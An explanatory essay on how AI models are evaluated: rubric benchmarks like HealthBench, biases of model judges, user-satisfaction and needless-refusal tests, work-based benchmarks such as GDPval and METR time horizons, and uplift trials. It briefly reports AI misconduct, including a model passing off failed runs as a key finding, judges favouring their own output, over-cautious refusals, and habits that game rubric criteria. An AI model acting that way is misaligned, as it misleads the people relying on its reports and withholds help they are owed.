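The answer gets 8 of a possible 20 points, or 40%. Without the ibuprofen it would get 80%. An answer that explained the risk and asked about symptoms but never mentioned the hospital would get 10 points, or 50%. It would rank above the answer that sends the father to hospital but suggests ibuprofen, and many doctors would probably disagree with that order. The weights are judgements about how much each mistake matters, and changing them can change the ranking.

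Criteria can also overlap. In an example that Ravichandran and colleagues take from HealthBench, a user asks about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop. An answer that fails to say "call for help" misses a criterion worth 10 points and meets one worth −10, so this one omission lowers its total by 20 points. The example answer got 7 points for mentioning fluids, so its total was −3 and its final score was zero.

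Researchers can break a rubric score into parts, such as accuracy and completeness, which they can't do with a single vote between two answers. Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 HealthBench questions to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews got 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians who wrote the rubrics had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

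### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rather than a physician, decides whether each new answer meets each criterion. OpenAI checked the model's verdicts against physicians' verdicts on the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. Equal weight is important because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

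Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the physicians' verdicts and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.681 between physicians. The grader is about as reliable as a second physician, but that is a fairly low standard here, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, usually with only two voting. Differences in how strict the physicians were explain little of this disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller conversations might reduce the disagreement a little, but most of it remains unexplained.

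The criteria can also be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, compared 1,135 criteria from a later version, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the checking, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%.

### A rubric benchmark from 2026

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark for current clinical practice in China. It has 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria worth one point apiece. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria.

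The team worried that an answer could collect points for scattered details while omitting something essential. They therefore added a second score, which gives no credit for the first nine criteria:

credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21.

An answer that meets 20 of 30 criteria scores 11/21, or 52%, instead of 67%. The models scored between 17.8% and 32.9% by this method. But the threshold depends only on how many criteria an answer meets, so an answer can pass it and still omit the essential point.

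The team chose the threshold by asking physicians to answer 285 of the cases and having other physicians grade their answers. On average, the physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria, less than any of the models met. The comparison may understate the gap, because the team had removed cases on which earlier models did well and says the GPT-5.1 judge that graded the models was strict.

A model can outscore a doctor without giving better medical advice, because a busy doctor leaves out what seems obvious or unimportant, while a model that mentions everything will meet more criteria. When a rubric is made up mostly of positive items, an extra paragraph can add points and rarely loses any. HealthBench Professional now has a length-adjusted score, which *InclusionMed* (2026) uses.

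### Errors that model judges make

A model judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order. An early version of Claude did so 24% of the time and usually chose whichever answer came first. Many judges still have this problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent of four judges and 53% for the least consistent.

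Other research finds much less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of pairs in which a judge chose the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for a small Qwen model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) concluded that position bias had almost disappeared from the newest judges. Newer judges are probably better, but the studies also measure bias differently. If a judge always picks whichever answer comes first in 20% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 20%, it has no bias on average, yet swapping the order changes 40% of its verdicts.

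**Length.** Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* still found a length bias in all five 2026 judges it tested.

Model judges may favor their own output. In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but the data were too limited to show whether this was bias. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. It had different judges compare GPT-5.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 500 requests. GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1's answers in 80.6% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own in 83.8%, so the two judges can't both be right. However,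 Claude Opus 4.7 preferred Gemini's answers to its own 74% of the time.

A rubric doesn't eliminate model judges' bias toward their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overestimated its own HealthBench score by nearly 11 points, though Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers.

A judge that can't solve a problem can't reliably grade answers to it, and even one that can solve it may be misled by the answers it is grading. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 comparisons on ten maths questions, including at least one question it could solve when asked separately.

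### How much the remedies recover

The simplest remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. This prevents false wins but loses information. For the judge that reversed 53% of its verdicts, more than half the comparisons would become ties.

Zheng and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues measured the effects of several other remedies:

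| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the judge three examples of good grading | Verdicts unchanged by a swap | 65% | 77.5% |
| Have the judge solve the problem before grading | Wrong maths answers accepted | 70% | 30% |
| Give the judge its own earlier solution as a reference | Wrong maths answers accepted | 70% | 15% |
| Correct for length by regression | Variation in win rate between concise, ordinary and detailed answers | 25% | 10% |

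The reference solution helps only if it is correct, so for harder problems it has to come from someone other than the judge. Better judges may also still favor their own answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites research that found no strong relationship between how much a model prefers its own answers and how well it judges.

Rubrics work better when experts write the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones made judges about 27% more accurate in one benchmark. *Xpertbench* (2026) also gives its judge examples of experts' grading, so that the judge applies the criteria more as the experts would.

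### Agreement with users

A model judge that agrees with physicians or graduate students may still disagree with the person who needs help. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* with 90 situations involving private information, such as replying to an email or summarising a meeting. GPT-5 wrote a response to each. At least five of 94 participants rated each response for helpfulness and privacy, and five model judges each did so five times.

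Participants found the responses helpful in 87% of their ratings, but they often disagreed about particular responses. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.36 among participants and 0.78 among the judges. The correlation between a judge's ratings and the participants' average ranged from 0.24 to 0.68, depending on the judge and the question.

Those correlations somewhat understate the judges' accuracy, because the average of five people's ratings is unreliable when they disagree this much. By a standard approximation, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.86. The best judges did reasonably well against that limit, but the worst did badly.

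The model judges made some objective errors. In one case, Emily asked John for tips on finding a job, and the response told her about a friend's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants noticed that this didn't answer her question, but the model judges rated it helpful in all 25 attempts. In another case, one judge found no sensitive financial data in a text that contained credit card details.

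Other disagreements had no right answer. One message to a childcare support group included the children's names. Three participants thought this violated their privacy preferences and two thought it was fine. A judge that matched the majority would still be wrong about the other two. Making it more accurate about the average opinion would not fix this, because it would need information about those two people. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), which surveyed 677 people, also concludes that capturing a general view of privacy can be very different from representing individual opinions.

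### Judging satisfaction from real conversations

Hong and colleagues, several of whom work on Tencent's assistant Yuanbao, built UXBench from more than 70,000 interaction logs of a Chinese assistant instead of asking people for ratings. The users had agreed to share their logs. A sample of 40,000 conversations contained only 65 explicit dislikes, so the researchers also looked for users who complained, repeated or rephrased their question, or moved on too quickly to have read the answer. For a 100-character answer, that meant sending the next message within 15 seconds. These signs are less certain than a dislike, since someone may rephrase a question because they have thought of a better one.

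The first of the benchmark's three tasks asks a model to predict whether a user was satisfied. It has 1,000 cases of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time. These are results for some of the 26 models, plus a judge that the researchers trained on about 17,000 examples of explicit user feedback:

| Judge | Correct on satisfied users | Correct on dissatisfied users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
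| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 55.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 49.3% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% |
| Judge trained on user feedback | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% |

All 26 models were better at recognising satisfied users than dissatisfied ones. Three people with customer service experience had overall accuracies of 66% to 74% on small samples, so the best models are about as accurate as people. But these three recognised 72% to 76% of the dissatisfied users, which only the specially trained judge matched.

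Users were most often dissatisfied because the answer was too long or repetitive (34% of cases), while factual errors accounted for 11%. A judge biased toward long answers would therefore reward what most often annoyed these users. Asking the judge to work out what kind of person the user was before giving a verdict raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average.

In the other two tasks, models write answers and the trained judge grades them. On 4,900 requests that had originally left users unhappy, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1% of its answers rated good, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 44.5% and GPT-5.5 with 41.2%. Newer models tended to do better, but the relationship was moderate. On 500 conversations in which the user had already complained, no model scored above 12.8%. Apologies made up 46% of the strategies in these replies, and direct corrections made up less than 4%.

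These scores predict what users would think, because no user saw the new answers. As a check, five people compared 30 pairs in which the trained judge had rated one answer good and the other bad. They preferred the answer rated good 83% of the time. The judge's training data came from Chinese conversations, so the judge may have learned preferences that users elsewhere don't share.

### Needless refusal

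A safe answer can be no help at all. Some tests measure needless refusal by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 of these, including one that asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 requests that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by agreeing to everything. Comparing models requires both refusal rates. If two models each refuse 95% of the harmful requests, but one refuses 2% of the harmless requests and the other refuses 30%, the first is clearly better, yet a test of harmful requests alone would rate them the same.

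Refusals seem rare in ordinary use. In UXBench, only 9 of the 1,000 dissatisfied users had a problem with safety or refusals. But UXBench excludes conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content, and needless refusals are probably most common near those subjects.

Caution can also make an answer less useful without causing a refusal, and a test that counts only refusals would miss this. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can protect privacy by removing so much detail that its reply no longer serves its purpose. When Hong and colleagues compared good and bad answers to the same request, the good ones tended to give practical guidance rather than being overly cautious.

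Rubrics can detect excessive caution if they give points for useful content. In the head injury example, a model that declined to give medical advice would get 0 out of 20. An answer that only recommended ibuprofen would get −8 points, which the scoring rule also turns into 0. Evaluators would have to look at the points before that adjustment to distinguish an unhelpful answer from a dangerous one.

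### Explicit criteria or an overall judgement

The main advantage of an explicit rubric is that other people can audit it. A cardiologist can object to a particular criterion or its weight, and a developer can see which criteria a model failed. An overall verdict is much harder to challenge, since the judge's written explanation may not be the real reason for its choice.

An overall judgement can take account of qualities that a rubric leaves out. Hong and colleagues had three judges score answers on rubrics that used the same broad dimensions for every request. The judges recognised only 20% to 42% of dissatisfied users this way, compared with 56% to 65% when they gave a simple verdict. Criteria written by an expert for a particular case, like those in HealthBench, might do better, but they cost far more to produce.

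Developers can also train models towards explicit criteria. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes using HealthBench to measure the company's own progress. That use is reasonable, but some criteria recur across many cases. In *ClinConsensus*, about 40% of the criteria appear in more than 20 cases each, and these mostly concern safety and communication. A model could meet many of them through general habits, such as ending every answer with advice to see a doctor, without understanding the patient any better.

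Developers can also train models to score well on an overall judgement, as the longer answers on AlpacaEval showed. Keeping part of a rubric private would make it harder to train against, but also harder to audit.

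## Do tests built from real work capture what skill benchmarks miss?

Rubrics and votes usually cover one answer to one request, but most jobs involve more. Suppose a retail chain asks an analyst which of its 30 shops to close. She has to decide which figures matter, combine sales records with leases and wage bills, notice that one shop's sales look poor only because it shut for repairs in March, and write a page the directors can use. Skill benchmarks test arithmetic, reading and writing separately and usually supply the right figures, so a model could do well on all three and still recommend closing the wrong shop.

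Errors also build up over a long job, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi, so noticing and fixing mistakes matters much more in real work than on an exam question.

Three well-known tests try to measure this kind of work:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts in 44 occupations | 240 projects that freelancers did for clients | Mostly software tasks |
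| Grading | Experts compare the model's work with a professional's | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work | Mostly automatic checks |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | Varies widely |
| Best result at launch (2025) | Just under half won or tied | 2.5% accepted | About 1 hour |
| Later result (2026) | 74% (February) | 15.8% (July) | Up to 27 hours (November) |

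### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wide range of office work. It started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and picked 44 occupations in which people work mainly on computers, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a customer quote using a price list and international health standards that the manager must find online.

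An expert compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 71%, with 50% wins. Counting ties narrows the gap between them from 10 points to 3. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's version.

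The comparisons show how often a model loses but not how badly, so a 74% score doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of these people's work. A slightly clumsy price quote and one with the wrong prices each count as one loss, though the second could cost the company a lot of money.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork. Clients paid an average of about $600 per project. Evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result, so the index leans towards design, animation, architecture and audio. For example, one client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The median working time was 11.5 hours according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, far below the 29-hour average, so a minority of very long projects must account for much of the total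 time.

Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider the model's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that meet this standard. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Out of 240 projects, the three models' rates correspond to 38, 20 and 15 successes. The five-project difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

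Fable's first published rate, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted its run. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* points out that Fable would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the others, even if it had failed all 22 missing projects.

Better test conditions also contributed to the rise. In the first runs, models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In the July round, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software, so those two changes can't explain most of the increase.

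In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Someone voting on the pictures might have chosen GPT-5.5's work, while a client who opened the 3D file would have rejected it.

The Center for AI Safety also built a model judge that opens the files in the proper software. The team tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on two new ones. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human judges' figure, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from the human judges. It still ranked the models almost correctly. The rates were probably inflated because inspecting a 3D project requires the same skills as making one, and current agents are weak at those skills.

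### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then ran models on the same tasks. It used the results to estimate each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

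The estimate comes from the familiar S-shaped curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t)).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so each doubling of the task's length lowers the value in brackets by the same amount.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and an invented slope of 0.6 per doubling. A task that takes a person 108 hours is two doublings above that horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%.

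| Time a person needs | Doublings from the horizon | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6.75 hours | −2 | 77% |
| 13.5 hours | −1 | 65% |
| 27 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 54 hours | +1 | 35% |
| 108 hours | +2 | 23% |

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in far less time. The model may still be unreliable on shorter tasks. With this slope, it would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 5.4 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 8 minutes. A firm that can't check every result would care more about those two figures than about the 27-hour horizon.

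The formula also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. That seems to hold for software, but the Center for AI Safety found that it fails on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A time horizon therefore applies only to the kind of task used to measure it.

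### METR's November 2026 results

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year. Before 2024, growth was about threefold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post on an earlier update. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

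Models do worse on tasks that need judgement, although they are improving there too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because software can check the answers, but nobody can check a research plan that way.

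METR also says in the title of its November results that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set as nearly saturated by February. When a model solves almost every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most of the tasks in the set, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

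Adding longer tasks solves this problem only briefly. If horizons grew tenfold in a year, a 27-hour horizon would reach 270 hours, and timing one person on one task of that length would take almost seven working weeks. For tasks that need judgement, METR's own researchers also have to grade the results.

Work inside companies may also be less tidy than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons at 80% success are 33 times longer when extrapolated from benchmark scores (the Epoch Capabilities Index) than in OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than in Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons directly and the companies may define a task or a success differently, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

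### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly. The project grew out of Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his work to AI agents, which failed every task. Epoch then widened the test to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research.

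Models have to find the background they need, use software and deliver a finished product. Epoch grades the product by hand against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely give the task to the model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard on any task in the results from 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index.

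On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes the other weaknesses harder to fix because a model that overrates its draft is less likely to revise it. The models did better on a more narrowly defined task, analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

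*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a clearer example of such failures from an earlier round in October, when the leaders were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, but it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up. Astra instead presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

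Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. Its chart was hard to read because it contained too much information, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. Fable could presumably draw each element, but it misjudged what to leave out. An ordinary benchmark would rarely detect this failure, because its questions don't require the model to choose what to show.

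A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. In October, for example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Hong, Burnham and Bye add that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. That is a demanding standard, since people's first drafts often need revision too.

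The choice of tasks also makes the overall result look somewhat worse. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will mostly be ones that models fail. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies to the remaining tasks, not to everything Epoch's staff do.

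### Is the 17-point gap a trait that benchmarks miss?

Two models with the same value on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 17 points apart on real work. If one number captured a model's ability, they should have done equally well, apart from noise. The graders' remarks suggest the gap arose because pooled benchmarks contain little that tests judgement, so a model can match another on the index and still be worse at deciding what matters.

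The previous pair of models fits the index much better. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, and both averaged 65% on Epoch's work in October. If the index misses an important trait, these two models must have had about the same amount of it.

Specialisation could also explain the November gap. In Lee's separate scores for the October models, GPT-6 Astra is ahead in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The "Claudiness" component in Epoch's earlier analysis suggests that Anthropic's models are relatively strong at multi-step computer tasks. If the newer models differ in the same way, existing benchmarks contain some of the missing information, but averaging their scores into one number hides it.

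The small number of tasks is a more basic problem. In an invented example, Claude leads by 45, 30, 10 and 5 points on four tasks and trails by 5 on a fifth. The average lead is 17 points, but the standard error is about 9, and with five tasks the 95% interval runs from about −8 to 42. A different set of five tasks might have shown no gap.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, another work-based test, which used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they considered it poor at software engineering. The two tests cover different work, so both rankings could be right, and together they are a good reason not to treat "real work" as one ability on which Claude leads.

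The evidence that all the models lack judgement is stronger than the evidence about which model has more of it. Epoch found this weakness in all six models it tested, and METR found much the same when it asked models to design evaluations. But both organisations study AI, and their staff graded work in their own specialty. A similar test at an accountancy firm or a hospital would show whether the weakness extends beyond AI research.

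### How these tests differ from a job

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give a model complete instructions and only the files it needs. The model delivers its work once, and nobody answers questions or gives feedback. These tests can't reward a model for asking the client what the work is for, or for saying that the request makes no sense, although both are part of being helpful. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would show that people can delegate more tasks, not that a model can replace them in their jobs.

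Some newer tests are deliberately messier. Mercor's APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and law, and hides the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30% in February. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which spreads the information for each project across thousands of messages, emails and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 led that test but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. This scoring is strict, since a model that met each of 20 criteria 85% of the time, independently, would meet them all only 4% of the time. But no model met half the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks, so strict scoring only partly explains the low results.

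Even a messy task leaves out much of a job. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives meetings and building clients' trust over time as examples, and quotes OpenAI's view that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks".

None of the tests samples work evenly. GDPval gives each of its 44 occupations the same number of tasks, however many people do that job, and excludes mainly physical work. The Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia, and METR's tasks lean towards software. Kan and colleagues think sampling by share of the economy is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. They leave out government and real estate to concentrate on fields where the best models are worth their price. That choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but people in the excluded fields, such as property managers, would learn little from the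 results.

Grading remains the main practical obstacle. Professionals can disagree about the same piece of work, and the original studies used at least two judges per comparison for GDPval and three for the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham also question how closely the judges think like paying customers, who might notice problems that a quick inspection misses. Model judges would be cheaper, but OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The cost of expert grading keeps these tests too small to reliably separate models that are close in ability.

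## How much does a model improve what its users achieve?

Most tests of real work give a model instructions and files, then grade what it produces alone. But people using a chatbot usually describe a problem in their own words, read the reply, decide how much of it to believe and then act. A capable model can fail to help if any of these steps goes wrong, so some researchers measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with a model and without it.

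### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions about tenants' rights correctly. People working alone get 45% right, and similar people who can consult the model get 50%. The uplift is

50% − 45% = 5 percentage points.

The model's own score doesn't appear in this calculation. A second model could have a lower score and help much more, perhaps because it asks to see the lease before it answers:

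| | Model alone | People alone | People with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
| Model B | 80% | 45% | 60% | 15 points |

A benchmark would rank Model A first, but tenants would be better off with Model B. Without results from people who worked alone for comparison, nobody could tell whether 50% was a good result.

The two groups also have to be alike. People who choose to use a chatbot may be younger, more confident or better at looking things up, and any of these could explain a difference in their answers. A randomised controlled trial assigns the model at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Alternatively, the same people can do some tasks with the model and others without it, in a random order or with a random selection of tasks for each condition.

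Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who run "uplift" studies. They point out that the name is slightly misleading, because some of these studies find that AI makes people perform worse. They also found that choosing the comparison is getting harder as AI tools become part of ordinary work. For example, if the comparison group may search the web, they will often see summaries written by AI, and the trial will measure what a chatbot adds to those summaries.

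### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in Britain. The team collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now old.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, the doctors agreed on the best of five actions, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose an action and name the conditions they had considered.

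Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on web searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers measured how often a relevant condition came up at three stages:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
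| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions it to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant includes it in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one (odds of 1 to 2), about 47% of the control group would have. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, while participants with a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on the difference between chatbot users and the control group is roughly six points either way, so the chatbots might have helped or harmed slightly.

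The table shows two losses. The first happened during the conversation, often because the model had too little information. The researchers read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those, whereas a doctor would have asked about them. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

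The second loss came when participants chose which of the models' suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The team scored the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. A rubric benchmark such as HealthBench might detect a model that fails to ask about symptoms, but it can't detect the second loss, because no patient has to act on the answer.

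The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asked better questions could reduce the first loss, but to reduce the second it would also have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered most.

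### Novices in a laboratory

A trial with mid-2025 models found a similar gap between the models' test scores and how much they helped people. By then, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the trial's organisers in an account published by METR (2026). The organisers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted basic molecular biology procedures for eight weeks.

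The people with models were not significantly more likely to complete the three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The models probably did help people get further through the steps of each task.

Participants' inexperience with the models may explain some of the missing benefit. For instance, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help diagnose a failed experiment. Uplift therefore depends on how well people use a model as well as how good the model is, and it could rise as users gain practice or training even if the model stayed the same.

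### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 developers who knew their open-source projects extremely well, having contributed to them for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

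The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but it increased their time by 19%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers would have recommended these tools in a satisfaction survey. Even though they were judging something as concrete as their own working time, their impressions were a poor guide to what had helped them. The same was true of users' impressions of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

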